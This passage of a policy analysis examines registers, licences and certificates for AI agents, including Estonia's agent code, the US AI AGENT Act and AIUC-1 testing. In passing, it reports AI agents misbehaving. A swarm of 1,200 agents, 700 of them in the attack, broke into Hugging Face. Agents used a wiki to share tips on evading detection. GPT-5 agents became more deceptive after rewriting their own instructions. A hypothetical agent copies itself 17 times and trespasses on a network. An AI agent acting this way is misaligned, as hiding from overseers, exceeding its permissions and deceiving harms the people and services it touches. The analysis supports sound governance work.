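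An organisation with its own domain could also register its own agents if it met the same minimum standards. Drake works for 1id.com, which appears in the draft as an example of such an organisation. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. This version expired on 16 October 2026.

The Agent Community Foundation has been preparing a bid to run .agent, a possible new ending for web addresses, as a register of agents that deal with the public. The foundation would require owners to accept duties of transparency and liability, and would enforce those duties. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair and an adviser to the bid, also wants owners to carry liability insurance, because insurers have their own money at stake when they judge an agent.

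ICANN is giving priority to community bids, which can avoid an auction against commercial rivals. The deadline for bids was 12 August 2026, and Dyson hoped for a decision in 2027. Vercel, which makes AI tools, and the crypto company Unstoppable Domains could bid if there is an auction, and a commercial winner could set looser rules. Hugging Face and Oracle supported the foundation when Dyson wrote, but OpenAI and the other biggest developers had not signed on. An agent would not need a .agent address to trade, so an owner who disliked the rules could use a different address.

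Governments have started with standards. China has announced its first national standard for connecting agents, which includes a unified framework for managing their identities. Biometric Update, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the standard has seven parts and is meant to secure interactions between different organisations' agents.

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes it as voluntary and industry-led. NIST has asked how existing login standards should apply to agents, including how to limit an agent's permissions and how to withdraw them while it is working. According to the analysis, courts and customers will probably treat NIST's guidance as the normal standard of care, which could make the guidance hard for companies to ignore. A US bill,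 the AI AGENT Act, would create a register at the Federal Trade Commission.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has gone as far as drafting a law. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for official digital identities for agents (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). Under the plan, a user could have limited an agent to viewing data, for example, or to making payments up to a set amount. By September the government had made clear that agents would not get their own personal identification codes and that people would stay responsible for their agents (ERR News, *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*).

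The bill that followed lets a person register an additional "agent code". When an agent uses this code, a public or private service can tell that it is dealing with software and check a central database to see whom the agent represents. The government first meant to let companies register agents too, and to let one person register several. According to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, the government has dropped both ideas for now, so only private individuals can register an agent, and only one each. In the jacket example, the shopper could register an agent but the firm could not.

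The government allowed 12 days for consultation on the bill, which practitioners, public agencies and lawyers all criticised (Äripäev, *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit*, 2026). Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections. It called the text deficient and contradictory, and said that passing it unchanged would be dangerous and would not achieve its aims.

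The company's development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR News that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also gets a secure way to prove its identity and sign. Estonians do this with an ID card and PIN codes, or an equivalent on their phones. A code alone is like a username without a password. Ansper argued that if the tool were weaker than an ID card and people gave it all their permissions, the country's security would fall. Ansper also objected that the government had written the law before anyone had designed the technology.

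The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, replied that legal and technical groups were working in parallel and that the law should not delay a solution once one exists. Registration would be voluntary, and services would not have to accept the codes. Vahtras said the law would do no harm if the technology proved too difficult or expensive.

That reasonably answers the worry about wasted effort, but not Ansper's worry about security, because a voluntary scheme can still expose the people who join it. Dishonest operators would also have no reason to register, and a website could not be sure that a visitor without a code is a person.

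The cabinet approved the bill, an amendment to the Public Information Act, on 12 November 2026 (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026). Parliament still had to vote on it. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

### The cost to privacy

A central database of who uses which agent could reveal a lot about people's lives, especially if it also recorded every check that a shop, bank or clinic made. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design, from a workshop of 25 specialists in August, that tries to avoid this. An independent registry would record the person or firm behind each agent but give counterparties only a pseudonymous identifier, which would mean little to a passer-by, like a car's number plate. A marketplace could check that some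 legal person stood behind the agent, and ask for more before a large payment. If the agent caused harm, a legal process could reveal the name.

Hadfield and colleagues call these identifiers "pairwise". In existing login systems, that means each website receives a different one, so two shops can't compare records to follow the same customer. But a marketplace also can't warn others about a dishonest seller by publishing the seller's identifier, unless the registry helps. Drake instead makes each identity permanent, and its reputation follows it everywhere. This makes warnings easy to share, but also makes the agent, and often its user, easier to track.

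For ordinary shopping, pairwise identifiers seem the better compromise, since a marketplace mainly needs to recognise offenders who return to its own site. The weak point is the legal process, because few shoppers would go to court to learn who sold them a leaky jacket. The registry would need a cheaper way to handle small complaints.

### Rewarding operators for registering

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that much research tries to make agents safe by changing their behaviour directly. Even if that works, anyone dealing with an agent still needs to know who is accountable for it if its user tells it to break the law. An earlier paper by Chan and other co-authors, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that others could use to look up information about the system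 before dealing with it.

Neither idea gives an operator much reason to take part. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, tries to supply one by borrowing from company law, under which owners register a business partly because they then risk only what they have put into it. The framework has three levels:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration records defined attributes and gives legal protections in return.
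- Full registration also requires a bond, which software holds, and an agreement on how to settle disputes.

One incentive Werbach proposes is limited liability, which courts could set aside when an operator abuses it, as they sometimes do with companies. The bond works like the escrow in the earlier market experiments.

Limiting operators' liability to encourage registration can leave counterparties with less compensation. Suppose an agent sells 200 leaky jackets at 100 each, and its operator has posted a bond of 5,000. If limited liability protects everything else the operator owns, the buyers recover only a quarter of the 20,000 they paid. Without that protection, they could pursue the operator for the rest. A lower cap on liability would therefore attract more registrations but make each one worth less to a victim. Setting the bond according to the agent's volume of sales would help,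 though a fast-growing agent's sales could outgrow its bond.

Werbach expects registration to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, which would let the system sustain itself without a government mandate. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think voluntary adoption of their own registration scheme would be insufficient. Their doubt seems justified when the goal is to police dishonesty, because an operator that plans to cheat gains more from being untraceable than from the cheaper insurance and customer trust that an honest operator may value.

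### What a cheated shopper could learn

Suppose the jacket leaks and the shopper complains to the marketplace. What the marketplace could find out about the selling agent depends on the design:

| Design | Could the firm's agent take part? | What the marketplace could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | The domain of the company that signed the agent's requests |
| Drake's register | Yes | The agent's permanent identity and type of hardware, but not necessarily an owner |
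| .agent, under the foundation's rules | Yes | The accountable owner |
| Estonia's agent code | No, individuals only | Nothing |
| Pairwise identifiers | Yes | That a legal person is responsible, with the name available through legal process |
| Werbach's full registration | Yes | The agent's identifier and attributes, and that a bond exists |

Being traceable can affect an operator's behaviour even if the register has no rules of conduct. In the condition g > p × s, p is the chance that an enforcer notices a breach multiplied by the chance that it can trace the breach to someone, because it needs to do both to impose the sanction. Suppose it notices 10 per cent of false claims and can trace half of those. Then p is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and deterring a false claim that gains 200 requires a sanction of 4,000. If a register makes tracing certain, p rises to 0.10 and a sanction of 2,000 is enough.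 If the enforcer notices no false claims, p is zero even with a perfect register.

The attack on Hugging Face shows the value and limits of tracing. Hugging Face needed OpenAI to identify the intruders, and once OpenAI did, others could seek to hold it responsible. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including this one. But OpenAI was already one of the best-known companies in the industry, and knowing that the agents were OpenAI's would not have warned anyone that they were about to break in.

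Some proposals would add information about conduct to the register. Hadfield and colleagues suggest an agent profile listing its underlying models and the evaluations they have undergone. They also want developers to publish regular reports on deployed models, which could include how often the models oversell or cheat. Blycha and colleagues would go further and have software check an agent's actions against legal rules as it acts, though they list testing this in practice as an open question. In each case, the evidence about behaviour comes from an evaluation or a monitor, and the register only connects it to the right agent.

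### Copies and swarms

Connecting evidence to the right agent is hard because an agent can copy itself, split its work among other models, and disappear. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks an agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent creates 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the plan.

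A similar incident has since happened at a larger scale. According to ERR News, METR found that 1,200 agents had collaborated in the incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. One set up a text forum for the others and named itself PHASEONE10841. Hugging Face most urgently needed to know whose agents they were, which a single credential traceable to OpenAI would have shown. A register with 1,200 separate entries would have been of little use to it.

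Arbel and colleagues call this link to a responsible human "thin" identity, and they say *IDs for AI Systems* offers a possible way to establish it. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, which distinguishes agents by their goals. Otherwise, a penalty could be imposed on an agent that had nothing to do with the offence, and the guilty one would have no reason to change.

Arbel and colleagues' solution is an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property and be sued, and each of its official acts would need a digital certificate. They expect the AIs in control to share that certificate only with other AIs that have the same goals, because a partner with different goals might waste the company's money. Over time, each A-corp would behave like a single agent.

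According to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina's Congress was considering a bill along these lines in August 2026. They warn that an owner could use such a company to shift its liability onto an agent. The idea also depends on agents responding to incentives, which the selling agents in Yang and colleagues' simulation barely did without prompting. For a marketplace, thin identity is probably enough for now, because the operator can reconfigure every copy at once.

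Even thin identity needs rules about copies. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to record an agent's ancestry and permissions, and to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds or 20 years. If the jacket firm's agent creates 50 helpers to write listings, each should carry a credential that traces back to the firm and gives it no more authority than its parent had. Registering every helper separately would be slow and would fill the register with agents that no longer exist. Estonia's limit of one agent per person avoids the problem in principle, but it is hard to see how it would apply when a single request creates 17 copies.

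### How many agents identify themselves?

A register helps only with agents that present their credentials, and it is difficult to measure how many would. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 Cloudflare report that more than half of internet traffic was no longer human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700 per cent. These figures show that agents are common, but they don't measure what share of agents disclose that they are agents, because a successfully disguised agent looks like a person.

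Websites fail to detect some agents that don't identify themselves, which makes self-identification look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 agents visit an online shop, 400 identify themselves, and the shop's filters catch 100 of the other 600. The shop counts 500 agents and concludes that 80 per cent identified themselves, when the true figure is 40 per cent. The same bias affects measurements of how many agents obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. A researcher could avoid this bias by sending known agents to a test website and recording how they identify themselves, though the result would cover only the agents in the test.

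Some operators would unintentionally leave agents off a register. According to the analysis on Mondaq, many organisations don't know how many agents they have. Those organisations could not complete a register accurately even if the law required it. The analysis also cites a survey by the software company Gravitee, in which only 14.4 per cent of organisations said their agents go live with full security approval.

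The agents that cause the most trouble may also be ones that nobody meant to release. ERR News describes research by a group called Nightingale Collective, which found that OpenAI agents had used a German programmers' wiki as a message board from May 2026, making 15,000 edits and exchanging tips on avoiding detection. OpenAI said it could not respond in substance because it had not seen the report. If the findings are right, a register would have stopped these agents only if the wiki had refused edits from every visitor without a credential, which would also have shut out human editors who did not prove who they were.

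## What would a licence for AI agents require?

A licence for AI agents would go further than a register by setting a standard of conduct and barring operators who break it. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would do part of this. It would make large platforms admit agents whose providers register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the FTC could remove providers that misbehave from the register. But the bill wouldn't prohibit unregistered agents, and nearly all its duties protect the agent's own user rather than the people the agent deals with.

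### When contracts and penalties fall short

Hadfield and Koh base their case for licensing on the limits of contracts. No contract covers every situation, and a developer likewise cannot specify an agent's goals for every situation, so nobody can be sure the agent is pursuing the intended goal. They therefore expect governments to want minimum standards for how developers train and test agents. They also suggest occupational licences for agents in law, finance and critical infrastructure, which would require specialised training for each field. Developers might also have to build agents that work only through approved protocols or on approved platforms, where someone can monitor them.

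A licence also helps where an operator couldn't pay a penalty large enough to deter a breach. Suppose an agent makes payments for clients, its operator could gain 2,000 from a breach, and the chance of detection is 5 per cent. Deterrence requires a sanction of 2,000 / 0.05 = 40,000. If the operator owns only 10,000, its expected loss is at most 500, which is less than the gain. A licensing authority could refuse that operator a licence or require a deposit of 40,000. The argument is much weaker for jacket listings, where each sale does little harm and a marketplace can refund the buyer.

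It is less clear what would replace a human professional's training and exams. The 2023 essay *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, says occupational licences usually involve an application, a fee and tests of skill, and in some professions character checks and continuing education. An agent can sit an exam, but passing is weak evidence of what it will do after its operator rewrites its instructions. It also has no career to lose, so the licence would have to belong to a person or firm with a livelihood at stake.

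Earlier US proposals differ on who would need a licence. Guha and colleagues describe a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would license companies to deploy sophisticated general-purpose models or models used in high-risk situations. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would license dominant platforms, including those that offer generative AI. Some organisations have called for professional licences for people who work in machine learning. These schemes regulate who may build or release AI, so an agent from a licensed company could still lie about a product.

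### How the AI AGENT Act would work

Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 June. He introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and he cited the attack. The bill would probably not have prevented the attack, because those agents were not asking any platform for access on a customer's behalf.

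The AI AGENT Act is mainly a competition measure. Its stated purpose is to "promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs". It builds on the ACCESS Act, Warner's 2019 bill to let people move their data between social networks and use independent services with those networks. Warner reintroduced the ACCESS Act as the U.S. Senate's *S. 1634* (2025), with Hawley and Blumenthal as co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's record of the AI AGENT Act lists Warner as the only sponsor. That act went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

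The introduced bill and the June draft are both 25 pages long and cite the same statutes, so the clauses probably changed little. A summary of the introduced bill by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also matches the draft on the main points.

The draft applies to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. It calls the agents it covers custodial user agents, meaning software that a user authorises to act on such a platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". If ShopBot, the company that runs the shopper's agent, wanted it to use a large marketplace, the process would look like this:

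1. ShopBot registers with the FTC, which may accept ShopBot's own statement that it meets the terms.
2. The FTC, or an independent certification body that it recognises, evaluates the registration within 180 days.
3. The shopper authorises the agent to do certain things on the marketplace, and can withdraw the permission later.
4. The marketplace verifies the permission and admits the agent through an interface built for agents, on the same terms as the shopper.
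5. If ShopBot or its agent breaks the duties in the Act, the FTC can remove ShopBot from the register and fine it.

The draft doesn't settle whether ShopBot could start work before the evaluation ends. Allowing this might give a dishonest provider nearly six months on the platform before anyone examined its claims, but forbidding it might make an honest start-up wait that long to earn anything. A certificate from a recognised body could shorten the wait, because it would create a presumption that the provider complies.

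A licence would attract operators because it would guarantee access. A store could no longer shut out an agent merely for identifying itself. If access were worth 1,000 a month, a registered agent would earn 12,000 in its first year. The licence would have force because the agent's provider could lose that income by misbehaving.

### Duties to the user and to everyone else

Under the June draft, a custodial user agent must

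- keep the user's data safe and use it only for the service the user asked for, never for advertising or sale,
- not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations,
- act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person,
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, and
- not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user expressly agrees and the same duties bind that agent.

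No contract or consent form can waive these duties. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* calls them "fiduciary-like", after the duties that lawyers and trustees owe to the people they serve. But lawyers also have duties to others. They can be disciplined for lying to the other side in a negotiation, and the draft has no equivalent rule for agents.

Suppose the jacket firm's agent were a custodial user agent and called the jacket "fully waterproof". The firm wants sales, so the claim seems consistent with its wishes. The lie could count as exposing the firm to foreseeable harm, because the marketplace might suspend its account. That argument is weakest when the firm is unlikely to be caught, which is also when it has most reason to lie. The duty to act prudently is a slightly more promising basis for forbidding the lie, though a regulator would have to decide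 that prudence includes honesty towards strangers. It is also unclear whether the firm could appoint such an agent, because the draft gives that right to each "end user" of a platform, a term that clearly covers the shopper but may not cover a merchant.

The duties also don't stop a seller from tricking the shopper's agent. Davis Wright Tremaine note that a seller might write a page to influence agents, either just to win a sale or to extract private data or an unauthorised purchase. They expect it to be hard to distinguish persuasion from interference.

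The counterparty's main protection is the platform's power to exclude an agent. The draft lets a platform refuse access if the provider has not registered, if the customer has withdrawn consent, or if the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". Because the last condition requires repeated activity, an agent that cheats one buyer might not meet it, and a platform that excluded the agent too soon could be breaking its duty to admit agents.

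The draft does much better on overuse. It lets platforms limit how often agents send requests and charge those that exceed the limit, as long as the fees are in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of giving access. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The developers' usage policies lack this restraint on the use of shared resources. Unfortunately, it wouldn't help a small shop, which has far fewer than 50 million customers.

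The draft leaves other harms to businesses for later, and requires the FTC to convene a group of agencies to develop proposals. The group would consider harm from agents acting through "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake", which covers most of what a counterparty might fear.

### Refusals, removal and fines

Amazon can exclude agents at will today, but under the draft a large platform would have to file its privacy and security standards for agents with the FTC, which would publish them. If it refused an agent under those standards, it would have to

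- give the provider its reasons,
- send the FTC a report, which would become public with sensitive details removed, and
- allow the provider a provisional 14 days to fix the problem, though it could keep the agent out in the meantime.

The provider could then appeal to the FTC. This would make it easier to tell whether a platform had blocked an agent for security or to protect its advertising. However, the draft applies these steps only to refusals on privacy and security grounds. A platform that accused an agent of repeated fraud would not have to follow them, although the provider could still file a complaint.

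Users and platforms can also file complaints. If the FTC finds a breach, it must "consider each individual user affected" as a separate violation when it sets a fine. This makes the fine rise with the provider's gain. Suppose a provider earns $5 for each user whose data it secretly sells. With 10 million users, it gains $50 million, far more than a single fine of $1 million. A fine of $100 per user would total $1 billion, or 20 times the gain, and the ratio would be the same with only 1,000 users.

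The rule does little for counterparties. If one user's agent defrauds 200 merchants, the FTC must find that the agent broke a duty to its user before it can impose a fine. The merchants might persuade the FTC that the user was harmed too, but the fine would then reflect one affected user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill before Congress does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent exceeds its authority. In the firm's example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that is far more expensive than the user expected. The hotel has an authenticated order for a booking the customer does not want, and the bill leaves existing law to determine who bears the loss.

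Deregistration is the heaviest sanction, but it applies to the provider, so it would cut off every customer's agent at once. The FTC might hesitate to do that to a company with 10 million users. The draft leaves it to the FTC to set rules on whether and when a provider could register again. Hadfield and Koh ask a similar question about an agent that breaks a contract by accident, and find no simple answer in economic theory. Lasting records let future partners avoid those who have cheated, but erasing the records sometimes sustains cooperation better.

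### Registration opens one door

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill's interface as a separate "door" for agents. The bill does not address agents that control the user's own browser and access a site as the user. Perplexity's Comet works this way on a laptop, so it could presumably keep operating without registering, though Amazon might block it or take action against its users.

The clause makes registration a condition of using the interface. Warner's office describes the draft more broadly, saying that only registered agents will be able to access large platforms and that this would keep out malicious software posing as a helpful app, like the one Cambridge Analytica used to gather Facebook users' data. Under the draft, a platform may turn away custodial agents whose providers haven't registered, but it has to recognise them first, and nothing in the draft makes it an offence to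 run such an agent.

The definition of a custodial user agent may also exclude agents that conceal themselves, because it covers only those that act transparently. The duties of loyalty and care may then not apply to them, so an operator could try to avoid the Act's obligations by being less open.

| | Basic register | Occupational licence | AI AGENT Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden without it | Nothing | Practising the occupation | Using the agents' interface |
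| Check before starting | Identity | Training, exams and sometimes character | Possibly only the provider's own statement |
| Rules of conduct | None | Duties to clients and often to others | Duties to the user |
| Main sanction | Removal from the list | Loss of the right to practise | Loss of the interface, and fines |

Guha and colleagues warn against relying on the labels "registration" and "licensing". They distinguish registration, which is closer to ticking a box, from licensing, in which an authority reviews each applicant before granting permission. But the US "registers" pesticides only after weighing their costs and benefits, which is effectively licensing. The AI AGENT Act could move closer to licensing if the FTC refused self-attestation and examined every provider before admitting it. Even then, the licence would cover only one route onto platforms. To license agents fully, Congress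 would have to prohibit unregistered agents from acting on platforms by any route. To protect counterparties, it would also have to add duties towards them.

### Can anyone check the duties?

A regulator can fairly revoke an agent's licence only if it can tell whether the agent has kept its duties. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that the means of checking do not yet exist. Goodman wants records that show what an agent did and why. Such records could reveal that the agent was secretly working for the platform. But an agent's written reasoning does not reliably show why it acted, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them.

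Loyalty is especially hard to verify because users' wishes are often unclear. A shopper may care about price, quality, ethics and status without ever ranking them. If ShopBot's agent buys a jacket from a company that pays ShopBot a commission, the agent may have favoured ShopBot or guessed wrong about what the shopper wanted. Goodman thinks the two will be difficult to tell apart.

The objection is weaker against the duty to keep records, since the draft asks for records of actions, which ordinary software logs can provide. It would also be weaker against a rule of honesty towards counterparties, since an enforcer can check a statement about the jacket without knowing the agent's motives. The Act's drafters chose to protect the user, and so wrote duties that are harder to check than a ban on false statements would be.

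Goodman replies that acting early is "not fatal" if institutions can push the technology forward. Congress could, for example, fund research on auditing and encourage standards. This is plausible for logs and for ways to withdraw an agent's permission, because engineers know roughly what to build. It is riskier for duties that depend on an agent's motives.

Goodman also worries about political influence over the regulator, the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, which leaves the FTC more exposed to political pressure. A register gives the FTC a say in which companies' agents can reach tens of millions of customers, and an administration could use it to reward friends or punish critics. The public reports and appeals in the draft constrain platforms, but the FTC hears the appeals.

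### Who gains when permission is scarce

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, argued in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that licensing limits competition. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and Wheeler found that these protected the companies that held them more than the public. Only licence holders could take part, and they grew rich and used their influence to weaken their obligations. Wheeler was writing about licences for the most powerful AI models, which OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed, but the incentives would be similar for agents.

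The AI AGENT Act has nearly the opposite aim. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) presents it as a way for start-ups to compete with the biggest technology companies. The draft sets no limit on the number of providers and would require a platform that favours its own agent to offer rivals an equivalent interface. Goodman gives the example of Amazon's Alexa, which would have to serve the shopper's interests rather than Amazon's.

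Even so, the costs of compliance would favour large companies. If security, records and legal advice cost $500,000 a year, a start-up with 10,000 users would spend $50 per user, and a company with 10 million would spend 5 cents. The ban on using customers' data for advertising would also rule out a common way to fund a free service. Davis Wright Tremaine expects providers to turn to subscriptions or flat fees. Warner's office says they could also show advertisements based on the current page, or earn commission on sales if they still put the user first. Self-attestation would keep the cost of entry down, but it would also make registration weaker evidence of how an agent behaves.

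Wheeler's other objection is that unlicensed operations are cheap to set up. The FCC once shut down a pirate radio station that was little more than a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and Wheeler expected freely available AI models to make "pirate AI" just as easy to set up. An agent built on such a model and running in a browser fits that description.

Wheeler would instead set standards of behaviour for everyone and give a dedicated regulator the power to enforce them. The FCC does something like this for any device that emits radio signals, including the Tickle Me Elmo toy. Its standards limit a device's effects and leave the design to the maker. The equivalent for agents would be a rule against false product claims that applied to every seller. This avoids creating a privileged group, but someone still has to find the offenders, and the regulator cannot stop them from trading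 by revoking a licence, because they don't need one.

### Matching the licence to the harm

Guha and colleagues use the term "regulatory mismatch" for a rule that has little effect on the harm that prompted it. They doubt, for instance, that licensing language models would do much against biological weapons if the same information is in libraries, and suggest controlling laboratories and materials instead. A licence for AI agents might be similarly mismatched to the leaky jacket case. Consumer law already prohibits deceptive selling, so the main problem is that nobody notices the lie or can trace it. A licence without inspections would not make detection more likely.

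A licence could still raise the sanction. Where deterring a false claim takes a sanction of 4,000, as in the earlier example, an operator that earns 1,000 a month from licensed trade would lose that much after four months without its licence. But the threat of losing it has to be credible. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results in a federal database, and penalties for delay can reach thousands of dollars. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55 per cent of sampled trials broke the reporting rules, while officials avoided punishing anyone. They also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, so registration can improve conduct in some settings.

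The number of registrations could make enforcement even harder. Under the draft, a person who runs an agent only for personal use counts as a provider and has to register before using the interface. If 1% of the customers of a platform with 50 million registered, the FTC would have to evaluate 500,000 registrations. To finish within 180 days, it would have to evaluate about 2,800 a day, including weekends. It would almost certainly have to accept most of them without reading them.

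Agents also change faster than a licensing authority can review them. A provider that released a new version every 30 days would have replaced the one under review five times before the 180-day deadline. The draft partly avoids this by registering the provider rather than each version, but the evaluation may then describe software that nobody uses any more. The US Food and Drug Administration has faced the same problem with medical devices that contain AI, and has begun to let makers agree a plan for certain future changes when a device is approved. An agent's licence could similarly allow minor updates but require a new review when the agent gains a power such as moving money.

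A reviewer also needs to know what the agent is for. Guha and colleagues compare such a review to crash tests, which work because they imitate real accidents. A general-purpose model has no single use to imitate. This favours Hadfield and Koh's narrower version of licensing over a licence for agents in general. A regulator could use forged invoices and disputed instructions to test an agent that makes bank transfers, and could require a person to approve transfers above a set amount. It could not do the same for an agent that both sells jackets and books hotels, unless the licence confined the agent to one of those jobs.

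## What can a certificate say about how an agent will behave?

A regulator that can't examine every agent could rely on certificates from independent testers, as the AI AGENT Act would let the FTC do. A certificate can be good evidence of how an agent behaved in a test, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave over its next million tasks, even if the tester is honest and careful. The tester also has some reason to be lenient, because the company that wants the certificate usually pays for it. One researcher found that websites carrying a well-known trust seal were less trustworthy than sites without one.

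### Certifying a company or testing an agent

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how a company manages its AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit, in which an accredited body first reviews the management system's documents and design and then checks how well the system works. If a company runs selling agents for hundreds of shops, the auditors might ask who is responsible for the agents and how the company handles risks. They could be satisfied with the answers without checking whether an agent tells shoppers that a leaky jacket is waterproof.

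AIUC-1 is closer to a test of behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC reviews the standard every quarter and in January 2026 added controls for agents that speak, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026).

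| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A company's system for managing AI | A particular agent in use |
| Assessor | An accredited certification body | AIUC, and an auditor that AIUC has accredited |
| Validity | Three years | 12 months |
| Checks in between | Annual | Technical tests at least every three months |

In *What is AIUC-1*, Sigman (2026) explains how a company gets the certificate. Sigman works for Schellman, the scheme's first auditor, and so is an interested party.

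1. The company chooses an agent, typically the one with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the greatest potential to do damage.
2. AIUC reviews the company's policies, documents and safeguards, and helps it to fix any gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with adversarial inputs and looks for invented facts, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs.
4. The auditor compares all the evidence with the standard and writes a report.

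AIUC then issues the certificate, according to Sensiba, another of the auditors. The process takes most companies four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, but Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists quarterly tests as a condition of keeping it, so a company that skips one loses the certificate sooner. A buyer should also ask what happens when an agent does badly in a test, because the requirement to take the tests may not include passing them.

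Most of the controls protect the business that uses the agent and that business's customers. The main exceptions are the controls against misuse, such as cyberattacks, and the tests for harmful outputs. The AI testing company LatticeFlow, in its summary of the controls, includes deception, offensive content, bias and angry replies among those outputs. A test for deception might catch a false claim about a jacket, but only if the testers knew the facts about the jacket.

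The company also has a lot of control over what the certificate covers. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which tools and data the assessment includes. It could certify the agent that answers customers' questions and leave out the one that writes listings. A shopper who saw the certificate on the company's website would probably not notice that it didn't cover the agent that writes listings.

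### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester gives an agent 1,000 independent tasks and the agent breaks no rules. If its true rate of breaches is q per task, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − q)^1,000.

This chance falls to 5 per cent when q is about 0.003, so an agent that broke the rules in more than 0.3 per cent of tasks would pass without a breach less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 0.3 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. For any large test with no breaches, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. An agent with a breach rate of 0.3 per cent would commit about 3,000 breaches in a million tasks. The tested agent's real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that.

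| Clean trials | 95% upper bound per task | Breaches in a million tasks at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Whether 0.3 per cent is good enough depends on the task. It would be a large improvement for product listings, because most of the features that selling agents added in Yang and colleagues' simulation were unsupported. For an agent that moves money, 3,000 unauthorised payments in a million would be terrible, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

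The trials also have to be independent. A tester might reach 1,000 trials by writing 20 scenarios and rewording each 50 times. If the agent always reacts to a scenario the same way however it is worded, the test contains only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to 14 per cent. A certificate that gives the number of trials but not the number of distinct scenarios could be very misleading.

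### Why deployment may not resemble the test

Even a large and varied test measures only the agent as it was when tested. An operator can change the agent's instructions, tools or underlying model the next day. In the *Evolving Deception* experiment, GPT-5 agents became more deceptive after rewriting their own instructions, although the model stayed the same. Text can also improve behaviour, as the note about reputation did in Yang and colleagues' simulation. A test done before such a change is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour afterwards.

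AIUC-1 deals with this partly through its quarterly tests. According to an unofficial copy of the standard in myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing*, it also requires internal testing before a company deploys changes that need formal review or approval. But a company may not think that a new line in a prompt needs either. An agent that closes 5,000 deals a day could close about 450,000 between quarterly tests.

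A stricter scheme could record a hash of the model version, instructions and list of tools, and suspend the certificate whenever the hash changed. Any edit by the operator, even a corrected spelling mistake, would trigger a suspension, so most certificates would probably be suspended for much of the year. The scheme might also miss changes a developer made to a model it hosts. More modestly, AIUC has suggested to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that records of AI incidents include the affected configuration and the result of any reassessment. These records would at least show whether the agent that failed was the one that was tested.

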